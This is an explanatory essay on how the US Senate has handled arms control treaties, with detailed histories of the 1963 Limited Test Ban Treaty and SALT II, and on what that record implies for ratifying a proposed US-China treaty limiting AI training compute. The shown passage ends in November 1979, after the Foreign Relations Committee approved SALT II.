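# How the US Senate has treated arms control treaties, and what that suggests for an AI agreement

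## The two-thirds rule and the kind of AI treaty it would apply to

Under the Treaty Clause in Article II, Section 2 of the US Constitution, the president may make a treaty with the Senate's advice and consent, "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". An ordinary bill needs only a simple majority to pass. Since the 1960s, presidents have submitted treaties on nuclear tests, missiles and chemical weapons to the Senate, which approved most of them, some after years of delay, and voted one down. Presidents have also made a few agreements without needing a two-thirds vote, including the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

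The Senate's record on arms control treaties is relevant to AI because some researchers want governments to sign an AI restraint treaty. This would be a binding agreement between states, including at least the United States and China, to limit or pause the development of advanced AI. An American president who signed one as a treaty would need the same two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify it.

### The arithmetic

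A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators who vote, not two thirds of the whole Senate. If all 100 vote, it needs 67 votes, and 34 senators can block it. Absences reduce the number needed. For the December 2010 vote on New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, the Congressional Record's *Treaty with Russia on Measures for Further Reduction and Limitation* (2010) lists 71 senators in favour, 26 against and three absent. Two thirds of 97 is 64.67, so the treaty needed 65 votes and received six more than that.

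The two-thirds rule means that supporters must cast at least two votes for every vote against. If an opponent is absent, supporters need two fewer votes, while if a supporter is absent, they have one fewer.

A treaty can win a clear majority in the Senate and still fail. The best-known case is the Treaty of Versailles, which ended the First World War with Germany. In March 1920, 49 senators voted for it and 35 against, leaving it seven votes short of the 56 it needed, according to *Treaties and Other International Agreements*, a reference study that the U.S. Senate printed in 2001.

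If all 100 senators were ranked from most to least favourable to a treaty, the 67th would be the pivotal senator, whose vote completes the two-thirds majority. Neither party has held 67 seats in recent decades, so a president nearly always needs votes from both parties, and the pivotal senator has real doubts about the treaty.

### From signature to ratification

The executive branch negotiates and signs a treaty, but signing does not yet commit the United States to its terms. The secretary of state sends the text to the president, who transmits it to the Senate with a detailed analysis and a letter asking for consent. The president has no deadline and can hold a signed treaty back for years or never send it.

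In the Senate, the treaty goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which may report it favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or do nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that a treaty, unlike a bill, does not die when a two-year Congress ends. It stays with the committee until the Senate disposes of it or sends it back to the president. If the committee has reported a treaty but the full Senate has not finished with it by the end of the Congress, the committee must report it again.

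This makes it easy to leave a treaty without a vote, and the U.S. Senate study notes that senators have done this to weak treaties more often than they have rejected them in public. *Renegotiating Arms Control Agreements* (Woolf, 2015) counts around 20 agreements over 60 years that affected American weapons or military activities. The Senate voted down one. Three more stalled when it would probably have refused consent, though two of them got through later. Counting only lost votes therefore underestimates how often the two-thirds rule has stopped a treaty, at least for a time.

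Once the committee has reported a treaty, the majority leader chooses when to bring it to the floor. Under the full procedure, senators first debate the treaty's text. They then consider and vote on the resolution of ratification, a separate document that gives the Senate's consent and can attach conditions to it. Usually they agree unanimously to skip the debate on the text and go straight to the resolution.

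Opponents can prolong the debate until supporters win a cloture vote, which takes 60 votes and limits further debate to 30 hours. The Senate voted 67 to 28 for cloture on New START the day before the final vote, according to Kyodo News' *U.S. Senate ratifies new arms reduction pact with Russia* (2010). A treaty with 67 firm supporters has enough votes for cloture, but its opponents can still use up days of floor time that the majority leader wants for other business.

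The Senate gives or withholds consent to a treaty. If it consents, the president can ratify the treaty by signing an instrument of ratification, or decline to. The Kyodo News headline contains the common mistake of attributing ratification to the Senate. A treaty between two countries usually enters into force when they exchange these instruments, and one among many countries when a set number have deposited theirs. If a treaty requires public money or new criminal penalties, both houses of Congress must also pass a law to provide them.

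### Amendments and conditions

Short of voting no, senators who dislike part of a treaty can either amend the text or leave it unchanged and attach conditions to their consent.

An amendment is the more drastic of the two. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) explains that if the Senate changes a treaty's text, the president must reopen negotiations and get the other parties to agree before ratifying it. This is so hard with many parties that senators seldom have reason to try amending the treaty.

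The Senate can attach several kinds of conditions to a treaty. A reservation changes US obligations under the treaty without changing its text, and in a two-country treaty the other side has to accept it. An understanding interprets a provision, and a declaration records the Senate's opinion. Most of the rest, which the Senate simply calls conditions, impose domestic requirements on the president for reports, certifications, consultations or spending plans. Much of their appeal is that the other country does not have to agree to them.

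The Senate can add any of these terms by a simple majority, so 51 senators can set the conditions for consent even though they are too few to approve the treaty. A president who is a few votes short of 67 has good reason to accept terms that win over doubtful senators.

*Arms Control Ratification* (Woolf, 2015), written for the Congressional Research Service, found that the Senate had never made its consent to an arms control treaty depend on changes to the treaty's terms. Since the Second World War, the Senate had amended no arms control treaty and had only twice attached reservations that went to the other parties, once to the Geneva Protocol on poison gas, which the United States ratified in the 1970s, and once to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Woolf concluded that the history of arms control did not support some opponents of the Iran deal, who argued in 2015 that Congress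 had long forced better terms.

The Senate instead added conditions to treaties, and many of them after the late 1980s. Woolf counts 8 conditions and 4 declarations on the START treaty of 1991, and nearly 30 conditions on the Chemical Weapons Convention. New START carried 14 conditions, 3 understandings and 12 declarations. One of the conditions requires the president to certify every year that American satellites and other intelligence methods, together with the treaty's inspections, are good enough to monitor Russia.

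This finding covers only what the Senate wrote into its consent, but senators can also get new terms by not voting on a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, in 1974. Many senators doubted that seismic instruments could measure the size of Soviet tests, and the Senate held no vote. The two governments resumed negotiations in 1987 and agreed on closer monitoring in 1990, after which the Senate consented. According to Woolf, this is the only one of the four troubled treaties that negotiators reopened to meet the Senate's objections, which delayed its entry into force by almost 15 years.

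### Three legal forms

In international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty, whatever its title. US law defines the term more narrowly, and *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) describes three relevant forms of agreement. A treaty is an agreement that the president ratifies after two thirds of the senators present have consented. Both houses of Congress approve a congressional-executive agreement by ordinary majorities, as they would a law. The president makes a sole executive agreement under the office's own constitutional powers, without a vote in Congress.

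Mulligan cites estimates that more than 90 percent of American international agreements have been executive agreements of some kind rather than treaties. Arms control is one of the fields where presidents have traditionally used treaties, but the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on offensive missiles was a congressional-executive agreement, which both houses approved.

No court has said which subjects require a treaty. When opponents of the North American Free Trade Agreement sued over this issue, a federal appeals court called it a political question and declined to decide. But a 1961 law generally bars the executive from binding the country to reduce its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way, except by treaty or further legislation. It is far from clear whether a cap on training AI models would count as a limit on "armaments."

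The State Department's factors for choosing the form of an international agreement include how far it involves commitments or risks for the nation as a whole, whether it affects state laws, past practice, and what Congress prefers. An agreement that restrained the country's whole AI industry for years would score high on the first factor, so a president who tried to bypass the Senate could expect objections.

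### What a strict AI restraint treaty would contain

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a detailed draft of an AI agreement in November 2025. MIRI is an American research group that expects AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe if it becomes much more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that states hold off building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can show how to do it safely, which the paper suggests could take decades. The draft starts with the United States and China because a pause by only one of them would not last. It estimates that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months.

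Its central provision limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to open its code and data to review and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate rule would ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models, many of which anyone can download.

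When the draft came out, the industry had already trained models above the ceiling. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft mentions an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low on purpose, citing evidence that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year, so a fixed ceiling would gradually allow more dangerous systems. For the same reason, the draft restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Scientists would probably find this restriction the hardest to accept.

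The draft relies on tracking hardware to detect training that breaks its limits. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to locate every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, about $500,000 worth in 2025, and place it in a declared and monitored facility. This cut-off fits the draft's ceilings on training, because sixteen H100s, used efficiently, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP but two years to reach 10^24. A small hidden cluster would therefore be of little use to anyone trying to cheat. Monitors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Inside the facilities, the draft provides for inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. If these cannot establish what the chips are doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Large data centres could remain privately owned.

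Governments could also ask for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host country would have 24 hours to grant access, and no country would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. But only the Executive Council could order one. The council would at first have two members, the United States and China, and would act by consensus, so as the text stands either could veto an inspection of itself. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries gather their own intelligence and giving both everything the agreement's technical staff collect. It allows sanctions against a state that is trying to build superintelligence and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

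Some of the draft's key numbers could change after ratification. The technical body could revise the training ceilings unless a council member objected, and in an emergency its director could change them alone for 30 days. The Senate dealt with a similar problem in New START, which is run by a joint US-Russian commission. Under one of the treaty's conditions in the Congressional Record, the president must consult the leaders of the Foreign Relations Committee at least 15 days before the commission takes up any proposal for additional measures. They must discuss whether the change would amount to an amendment that needs the Senate's consent.

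A state could leave the agreement on 12 months' notice, and during that year it would have to cooperate with steps to ensure it did not leave with the means to build superintelligence. The United States would also need new domestic law to bind its own companies. Scher and colleagues point to the act that Congress passed in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms. A treaty this strict would therefore probably need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, plus ordinary majorities in both houses for the legislation.

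Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for all this does not exist yet. Milder agreements are also under discussion, including shared standards for testing models before release. MIRI itself suggests working up to the full draft in stages, starting with some sharing of information and a joint promise by the United States and China not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Advance notice of large training runs would follow. If these steps were non-binding, a president would probably not ask for the Senate's consent, since the executive branch claims the authority to make political commitments without Congress. Binding limits on training come later in MIRI's sequence, and they would raise the question of whether 67 senators would consent.

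## The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963: consent in exchange for safeguards

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, promising not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water. The Senate consented on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, after almost three weeks of floor debate, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*. The treaty needed 66 of the 99 votes cast. It got 55 from Democrats, President John F. Kennedy's party, and 25 from Republicans, so it would have failed without Republican votes.

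Earlier that year the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services and their chairman) had opposed Kennedy's plans for a test ban. He won them over, and reassured many senators, by promising to continue the nuclear weapons work that the treaty still allowed. The Chiefs called these commitments safeguards.

### What the treaty left open

Public pressure for a ban came mostly from fear of radioactive fallout. The three countries held 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). Fallout from an American test in 1954 reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

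Negotiators set out in 1958 to ban all nuclear tests, including those underground, but they could not agree on inspections. Distant instruments can usually detect an explosion in the air, but a small one underground is hard to tell from an earthquake. American officials therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. They first asked for about 20 visits a year and later for 8 to 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, went no higher than 2 or 3 and regarded the inspectors as spies. In July 1963 the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and finished it in less than two weeks.

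The Congressional Record's *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications of the Partial Test Ban* (1963) reproduces the treaty's text, which provides for no inspections. In his message submitting the treaty to the Senate, Kennedy explained that it prohibited only tests that the United States could police on its own. A country could test underground as often as it liked, provided no radioactive debris spread beyond its borders. It could also keep building weapons of every kind. Any party could withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject put its supreme interests at risk.

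### The Joint Chiefs' terms

The Chiefs had argued in April 1963 that the United States could keep its lead in nuclear technology only by testing in all environments. Burr and Montford judge that their testimony against a treaty would have doomed it in the Senate. Kennedy knew of the danger. On 9 July, before the final talks opened in Moscow, he met the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, and the Chiefs' chairman, General Maxwell Taylor. The JFK Library (2007) released a tape on which Kennedy discusses the Chiefs' opposition and the coming debate in Congress.

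After the negotiators agreed on a text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed it against four criteria, which they set out in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* of 12 August. First, the Soviet Union should not have or gain an important technical lead that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. Second, Soviet cheating should not seriously change the military balance. Third, the United States should be able to withdraw easily. Fourth, if the treaty fell short on either of the first two criteria, it had to bring compensating advantages elsewhere.

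It did fall short. The Chiefs thought that the Soviet Union was ahead in very powerful weapons and that the United States could not catch up without atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union, meanwhile, could use underground tests to close the gap in small battlefield weapons. But they expected political gains to make up for this, above all a deeper split between the Soviet Union and China and some restraint on the spread of nuclear weapons. Their greatest worry was "a euphoria in the West" that would weaken support for military spending. They backed the treaty on condition that the government adopted adequate safeguards, and they proposed four:

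1. The government would conduct "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" underground tests to improve American weapons.
2. It would maintain modern weapons laboratories, with research that could attract and keep good scientists.
3. It would stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required them or the Soviet Union broke the treaty.
4. It would get better at detecting violations and at following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

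The third safeguard reflected recent experience. Both sides had stopped testing in 1958, and when the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, the United States did not test in the atmosphere until the following spring.

On 14 August, the Senate's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, chaired by the Mississippi Democrat John Stennis, adopted a motion asking for these general aims to be turned into standards. The deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, replied nine days later in a letter that appears in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Supplemental Authorizing Legislation, Fiscal Year 1964* (1963), the record of a hearing on funding the safeguards. Gilpatric promised that underground tests would pursue as many of the goals of unrestricted testing as feasible, at a pace that used the laboratories' full capacity. The government would aim to be ready to resume atmospheric tests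 of existing weapons within about two months of a decision, of new designs within three months, and of weapons' effects within six. Taylor wrote the same day that these plans met the Chiefs' requirements as they then saw them.

The Chiefs supported the treaty unanimously but without enthusiasm. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told senators that he would probably have advised against the treaty if it were still a proposal, but that he favoured ratification now that the country had signed. Papers Past's *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty* reports his testimony and the opposition of General Power, who commanded the nuclear bombers and missiles of Strategic Air Command. Even so, the Chiefs' position changed expectations in Washington. By 18 August, the Democrat and Chronicle's *Quick Approval Seen For Test Ban Treaty* (1963) was predicting an overwhelming vote in favour.

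### Kennedy's letter and the senators it was meant for

On 9 September the Senate's Democratic leader, Mike Mansfield, and its Republican leader, Everett Dirksen, suggested that Kennedy restate his policy in writing. He did so the next day. Kennedy's *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* (1963) gives eight "unqualified and unequivocal assurances". Four of them address the Chiefs' safeguards. Kennedy promised to carry on underground testing "vigorously and diligently" and fund it, stay ready for atmospheric tests, expand detection and maintain strong weapons laboratories.

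In the other four, Kennedy said that the treaty would not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war, an assurance former president Dwight Eisenhower had asked for, and would not amount to recognising East Germany. He also said that the United States would act if anyone used Cuba to get round the treaty, and that work on peaceful nuclear explosions would continue.

The safeguards did not change the treaty or need Soviet agreement. By contrast, Texas Republican John Tower proposed a reservation that would have delayed the treaty until the parties added on-site inspections. This would have reopened the dispute that had blocked a wider ban. The Senate rejected the reservation 76 to 16 the day before the final vote, according to Voteview's *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 129*.

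Dirksen's support mattered because Kennedy needed at least 11 Republican votes. *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End* (Bunn and Rhinelander, 1999) says that the treaty lacked two-thirds support until Dirksen endorsed it two days before the vote. The turning point probably came earlier, given the forecasts in August and Dirksen's part in requesting the letter. Kennedy may also have made a private deal for Dirksen's support. Itemlive's *JFK's arms control treaty still major milestone* (2013) says that Kennedy agreed to Dirksen's request to drop an investigation of Sherman Adams, Eisenhower's former chief of staff, but a newspaper column written 50 years later is weak evidence.

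The safeguards had to satisfy senators like Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington state who favoured a strong military. He sat on both the Armed Services Committee and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, so he knew far more about nuclear weapons than most of his colleagues. In a 1963 broadcast (transcript held by the Minnesota Historical Society), Jackson was still uncommitted and said senators had to get all the facts. In the same programme, John Pastore, the Democrat who chaired the Joint Committee, welcomed the treaty and saw no risk in it.

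Jackson eventually voted yes. The treaty received 80 votes and would have passed without his, so the value of his vote was as a signal to other senators. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), call such a specialist an endorser. They use a mathematical model to argue that less informed legislators can trust the approval of a sufficiently hawkish endorser, even when they know the president won it with concessions, because a hawk would not accept a dangerous treaty in return for the concessions offered. By this reasoning Jackson's yes carried more weight than Pastore's, since Pastore had been in favour from the start. We cannot tell from the roll call how many senators followed Jackson, because the Chiefs and Dirksen were giving them the same advice. In 1979 Jackson used the same standing to oppose SALT II.

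Some senators who had asked for the safeguards still opposed the treaty. Stennis told the Senate on 6 September that the military risks were unacceptable and that he would vote no. Richard Russell, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee and the recipient of Gilpatric's letter, also voted no. The promises worked better on senators who were reluctant to be seen blocking the treaty. One complained that the country had been "blackjacked" into approval because 86 nations had signed before the Senate could consider the text, but still planned to vote yes and mentioned the administration's assurances.

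### What the safeguards cost

Five weeks after the vote, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that developed nuclear weapons, presented its plans to the Joint Committee. It had more than doubled its weapons-testing budget for the 1964 fiscal year, from $94.0 million to $203.8 million. Funding for underground tests and the laboratories' part in them rose from $88.0 million to $130.6 million, and funding for readiness for atmospheric tests rose from $6.0 million to $73.2 million. The AEC expected to spend $121 million on readiness over 20 months and then $20 million to $25 million a year to maintain it. In addition, the Defense Department was spending about $42 million on construction at Johnston Island, a Pacific test base.

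The AEC also asked for $17.9 million for 12 construction projects, mostly at the laboratories. They included a chemistry building, a cafeteria extension and a health laboratory. Officials had cut several of these from the original budget as less urgent. When Craig Hosmer, a California Republican in the House, asked why the health laboratory had suddenly become a priority, General Austin Betts of the AEC replied that the country had decided to show laboratory staff "that weapons work is still important". Hosmer suggested that the purpose was partly psychological, and Betts agreed.

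These figures overstate how much was new. The AEC told the committee that its revised spending on underground tests would be about the same as the previous year's. It had already begun some of the readiness work while preparing for another round of atmospheric tests. It covered the increase in operating costs with leftover funds and savings in other programmes, without asking Congress for a larger appropriation. A good part of the package therefore protected existing work from cuts.

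However, the AEC's figures leave out most of the Defense Department's share, which the department was still working out in November. *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty Costly but Vital* (Hosmer, 1963) put the full cost at about $1 billion in capital and $250 million a year. Hosmer was a critic who wanted the most thorough version of every safeguard, including either a new town at the Nevada test site or a rapid transit line to it from Las Vegas.

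### Did the safeguards defeat the treaty's purpose?

The United States moved its testing underground, where it held roughly 40 to 55 tests a year from 1964 to 1969 and around 700 between the treaty and its last test in 1992. EBSCO's reference article on the treaty says that underground testing increased, which is true compared with the 1950s, when the country held about half as many tests a year, nearly all above ground. But the underground pace had already reached a similar level in 1962 and 1963.

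The physicist Leo Szilard warned in a letter to a newspaper, which Hosmer quoted with alarm, that the treaty would probably harm the cause of peace if the government carried out its vigorous underground testing programme. Burr and Montford's findings partly support him. They conclude that the treaty helped the two superpowers develop new weapons by making underground tests routine. It also did little to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, one of Kennedy's main reasons for wanting a ban. France and China refused to sign and later tested weapons in the atmosphere.

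The treaty succeeded as a measure against fallout. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere, which Burr and Montford call a significant success for public health. They cite a tentative 2001 US government study that found fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

It is also hard to attribute most of the later tests to the safeguards. The treaty had left underground testing legal because Washington and Moscow could not agree on inspections, and four days before the Chiefs issued their statement, Kennedy had told the Senate that such testing would continue. The safeguards turned this intention into a public promise, backed by a budget and monitored by a congressional committee, which made it harder for later presidents to slow testing. But Kennedy promised underground tests only until a more comprehensive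 treaty became possible, and governments did not sign one until 1996.

Kennedy's defenders have good reason to say that a ban on all tests could not have passed. Khrushchev would not accept the inspections that Washington wanted, and conservative Republicans in the Senate had insisted on an even stricter system. It is less certain whether Kennedy could have passed the limited treaty with fewer promises. He won 80 votes, 14 more than he needed, with the support of the Joint Chiefs. Had they testified against the treaty, the loss of 15 of those votes would have defeated it.

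### Why later presidents copied the bargain

The 1963 treaty was a rare success for a Democratic president. In 1999, Bunn and Rhinelander could think of no other important security treaty since the 1940s that a Democratic administration had negotiated and the Senate had approved. Kreps and colleagues argue that dovish presidents have more trouble winning consent because senators suspect they would cut weapons even if the other side could not be trusted. A dove therefore has to concede more than a hawk would, and the concessions are usually extra military effort in areas that the treaty does not cover. Their case studies begin with the 1970s, but Kennedy's safeguards fit the description well.

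The bargain was also easy to repeat. A president could make the promises without renegotiating with Moscow, and could let the Chiefs decide which safeguards would be enough. Doubtful senators could then vote yes and point to the Chiefs' approval. Kreps and colleagues regard the Chiefs' backing as necessary for ratification, though not always sufficient. In 1999, when Bill Clinton asked the Senate to approve a ban on all nuclear tests, he offered safeguards too.

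This kind of bargain depends on the treaty leaving something valuable for the president to fund. Kennedy could offer the laboratories underground tests, which gave them much of what they had wanted from atmospheric ones. Under an AI treaty as strict as MIRI's draft, a president would have less to offer AI developers, because the draft restricts research into better training methods as well as large training runs.

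## SALT II in 1979 and 1980: a treaty that never reached a vote

Nine years after the test ban, Richard Nixon got two agreements on nuclear weapons through the Senate with little political damage to himself. He and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed them in May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles. The Interim Agreement, which was a congressional-executive agreement, barred both countries for five years from building more launchers for long-range missiles. The Senate approved each by 88 votes to 2.

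The Interim Agreement left the Soviet Union with more missile launchers than the United States. Figures from the historian Matthew Oyos add up to 2,348 Soviet launchers on land and in submarines, against 1,710 American ones. The United States had better technology, including missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, but critics could easily attack a gap of more than 600 launchers.

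Nixon dealt with the Joint Chiefs first. When they and the defense secretary, Melvin Laird, made a late demand for new weapons, he agreed to invest in the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. As Kreps and colleagues point out, he conceded little by agreeing. He had asked for more Trident money before the agreements were complete, and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, later described such programmes as steps the administration was "determined to do anyway".

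Nixon then turned to Henry Jackson, the hawkish Democrat whose support had reassured other senators in 1963. Jackson wanted equal limits. He settled for an amendment, backed by Nixon, that called for equal limits in the next treaty. The White House worried less about conservative Republicans. Nixon's aide Alexander Haig thought they had "nowhere else to go".

Kreps and colleagues argue that Nixon won the Senate's approval with few concessions partly because he was known as a hawk. But relations with Moscow were also much better in 1972 than in 1979, partly because of Nixon's own diplomacy, so it is hard to tell how much his reputation helped.

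### What SALT II limited

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. The treaty would have run until the end of 1985. It limited each country to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers at first, and later to 2,250. Within that total, at most 1,320 could be launchers for missiles with multiple warheads or bombers armed with cruise missiles. Each country could introduce only one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A separate protocol, due to expire at the end of 1981, barred both from deploying mobile intercontinental missiles, or ground- and sea-launched cruise missiles with a range above 373 miles.

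These limits required little change. In April 1979, *Time* reported that the United States had about 2,240 launchers, already just under the final ceiling. The Soviet Union would have to dismantle about 250, probably old ones. Walter Slocombe, who led the Pentagon's task force on SALT, recalls in *President Carter's Admirable Arms Control Legacy* (2025) that the Joint Chiefs endorsed the treaty as "modest but useful".

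The Joint Chiefs of Staff were less content in private. They wrote in a memorandum to Harold Brown, Carter's defense secretary, that they would prefer to restructure the treaty to correct its imbalances. Without those changes, they expected the imbalances to add to the military effort the country already needed.

Opponents complained most about two Soviet weapons. The treaty let the Soviet Union keep 308 very large missiles but barred the United States from building any, and it left out the Backfire bomber, which critics said could reach American territory. Brezhnev gave Carter only a personal assurance about how many Backfires the Soviet Union would produce. Some senators also doubted that the United States could detect cheating. The CIA had just lost the bases in Iran from which it monitored Soviet missile tests, and the Ohio Democrat John Glenn said he would vote no unless the administration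 could show it had other ways to verify compliance.

### Carter's search for an endorser

Carter had a reputation as a dove. In his inaugural address he said the country's ultimate goal was to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and soon afterwards he proposed much deeper cuts than his predecessors had discussed with Moscow. In 1977 he cancelled the B-1, the bomber that Nixon had promised the Joint Chiefs. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, later called that decision "politically costly". It also meant that Carter no longer had the bomber to offer hawkish senators as a concession two years later.

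The Democrats controlled the Senate, but several of them were hawks. Alan Cranston, the Democratic whip, counted votes in April 1979 and found 40 senators strongly in favour and ten leaning that way. Twenty were firmly against, ten were probably against and 20 were undecided. If the senators who were leaning either way voted as expected, Carter needed 17 of the 20 undecided.

A single endorsement could have won many of them over at once. Jackson was the obvious person to give it, and Cranston told Time that with Jackson's support "there would be no contest". The administration had tried to please Jackson by letting his protégé, General Edward Rowny, represent the Joint Chiefs in the negotiations. Rowny resigned just before the Vienna summit and then testified against the treaty. Jackson compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich.

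The White House then hoped for support from Howard Baker of Tennessee, the Republican leader, who had helped Carter win approval for the treaties that gave up the Panama Canal. But Baker was planning to run for president. Two White House aides predicted in May that he would look for a way to support SALT while making the administration pay "a huge and well-publicized price". On 27 June he came out against the treaty.

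That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. Carter's advisers thought he might be one of the few senators who could answer Jackson on military questions, and they expected others to follow him. Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, told a reporter that most senators had no time to master so complicated a treaty, "so you look around for somebody you can trust".

### The price of Nunn's support

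Nunn had some doubts about the treaty, including whether the United States could verify it, but he cared more about the military budget. Carter had promised 3 percent growth after inflation. On 2 August, Nunn and two colleagues wrote to Carter asking for at least 4 to 5 percent. The Joint Chiefs also wanted 5 percent, which Time estimated would add more than $6 billion to proposed military spending of $122.7 billion for 1980. Each extra percentage point would add about $1.2 billion in the first year, and more in later years if the higher rate continued.

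Kissinger, by then out of office, made similar demands when he testified that summer. He told senators to approve SALT II only on these conditions:

- The president and Congress would agree on extra military spending and a revised five-year plan. Congress would authorise the new programme before the Senate voted on the treaty.
- The Senate would state that the treaty did not stop the United States from sharing weapons technology with its allies.
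- The United States would declare that it would not extend the protocol on cruise missiles beyond 1981.
- The Senate would instruct American negotiators to remove the treaty's inequalities in the next round of talks, SALT III. The Soviet monopoly on very large missiles was one of them, although Kissinger had directed the negotiations that produced it.
- The Senate would link arms control to Soviet behaviour. The administration would report every year on Soviet conduct around the world, and the Senate would vote every second year on whether to continue any talks then under way.

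None of this needed Soviet approval, unlike the changes to the text that Jackson wanted. Kissinger said he would urge a no vote if the Senate ignored his suggestions. The State Department welcomed his general approach, and one senior official told Time, "We'll work out the dollars if that will get the treaty."

Carter himself was slower to agree. He publicly resisted Nunn's figure in July, and through the autumn he disliked the idea of spending more than the Pentagon had requested. Inflation was high, and his staff worried about appearing to buy votes.

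In a Senate debate on 18 September, Nunn argued that even 5 percent would not be enough (Congressional Record, 1979). Edmund Muskie of Maine, who chaired the Budget Committee and supported the treaty, objected to an amendment that he said would add $110 billion to military spending over five years. He said that interest in large increases had not surged until the SALT hearings, and that every list of extra weapons he had seen dated from after they began. He also thought inflation was a greater threat to the country than the Soviet Union.

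Other supporters of arms control had protested earlier. In March, before Carter signed the treaty, Democrats George McGovern and William Proxmire and Republican Mark Hatfield urged him not to violate the spirit of SALT by building up weapons it did not cover. McGovern calculated that by the time SALT II expired, both countries would have more than three times as many nuclear warheads as before the talks began.

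In return for his vote, McGovern also asked for a declaration that SALT III should reduce the treaty's ceilings year by year, and the Foreign Relations Committee agreed to it unanimously on 1 November. The Federation of American Scientists' *SALT III Emerging Out of SALT II* (1979) praised his tactics but acknowledged that the declaration could not bind a later Senate. Agreeing to it gave up little. If Carter had lost McGovern and his allies over the military budget, he would have had to win over an additional hawk to replace each of them.

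Carter offered part of the increase in early October and announced growth of about 4 percent on 12 December. It is uncertain how much of this he did for the treaty. Brown had said in May that the country would need all its planned increases with or without SALT II, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and events abroad gave Carter other reasons to spend more. But Carter later told the political scientist Dan Caldwell that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to extract promises of more money, and that he had not particularly objected.

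The new military spending did not settle senators' concerns about SALT II. Within days of the announcement, Nunn and 18 other senators sent Carter a letter about the treaty. The group had 11 Republicans and eight Democrats, including Chiles. Carter's reply, *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (Carter, 1979), thanked them for commending the new military programme, acknowledged their concerns about the treaty's terms, the military balance and Soviet conduct, and proposed early meetings. UPI's *Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner among 17 senators with concerns* reports that Nunn and Warner, a Virginia Republican, said the next day that the group's members would rather improve the treaty than defeat it.

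### Cuba, Iran and Afghanistan

While this bargaining went on, a series of crises made senators less willing to trust the Soviet Union. The treaty was already late. Oyos estimates that Soviet leaders, annoyed by Carter's recognition of China in December 1978, delayed the signing by three to four months.

At the end of August 1979, it became public that US officials disagreed about whether a Soviet brigade in Cuba was a combat force. The troops had been there since the missile crisis of 1962 and had no connection with long-range missiles. But according to Caldwell, whose research Kreps and colleagues summarise, the affair looked like an intelligence failure and so drew attention to the problem of verifying the treaty. It also weakened confidence in Carter and delayed the Senate's hearings.

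The Foreign Relations Committee began reviewing the treaty line by line in mid-October. Opponents proposed what senators called killer amendments, which would have required Soviet agreement. Eight of the 15 members firmly opposed these amendments, and none passed.

On 4 November, Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The committee still approved the treaty that month. Its vote of 9 to 6 was enough to send the treaty to the full Senate, but fell short of the two-thirds share Carter would need there.

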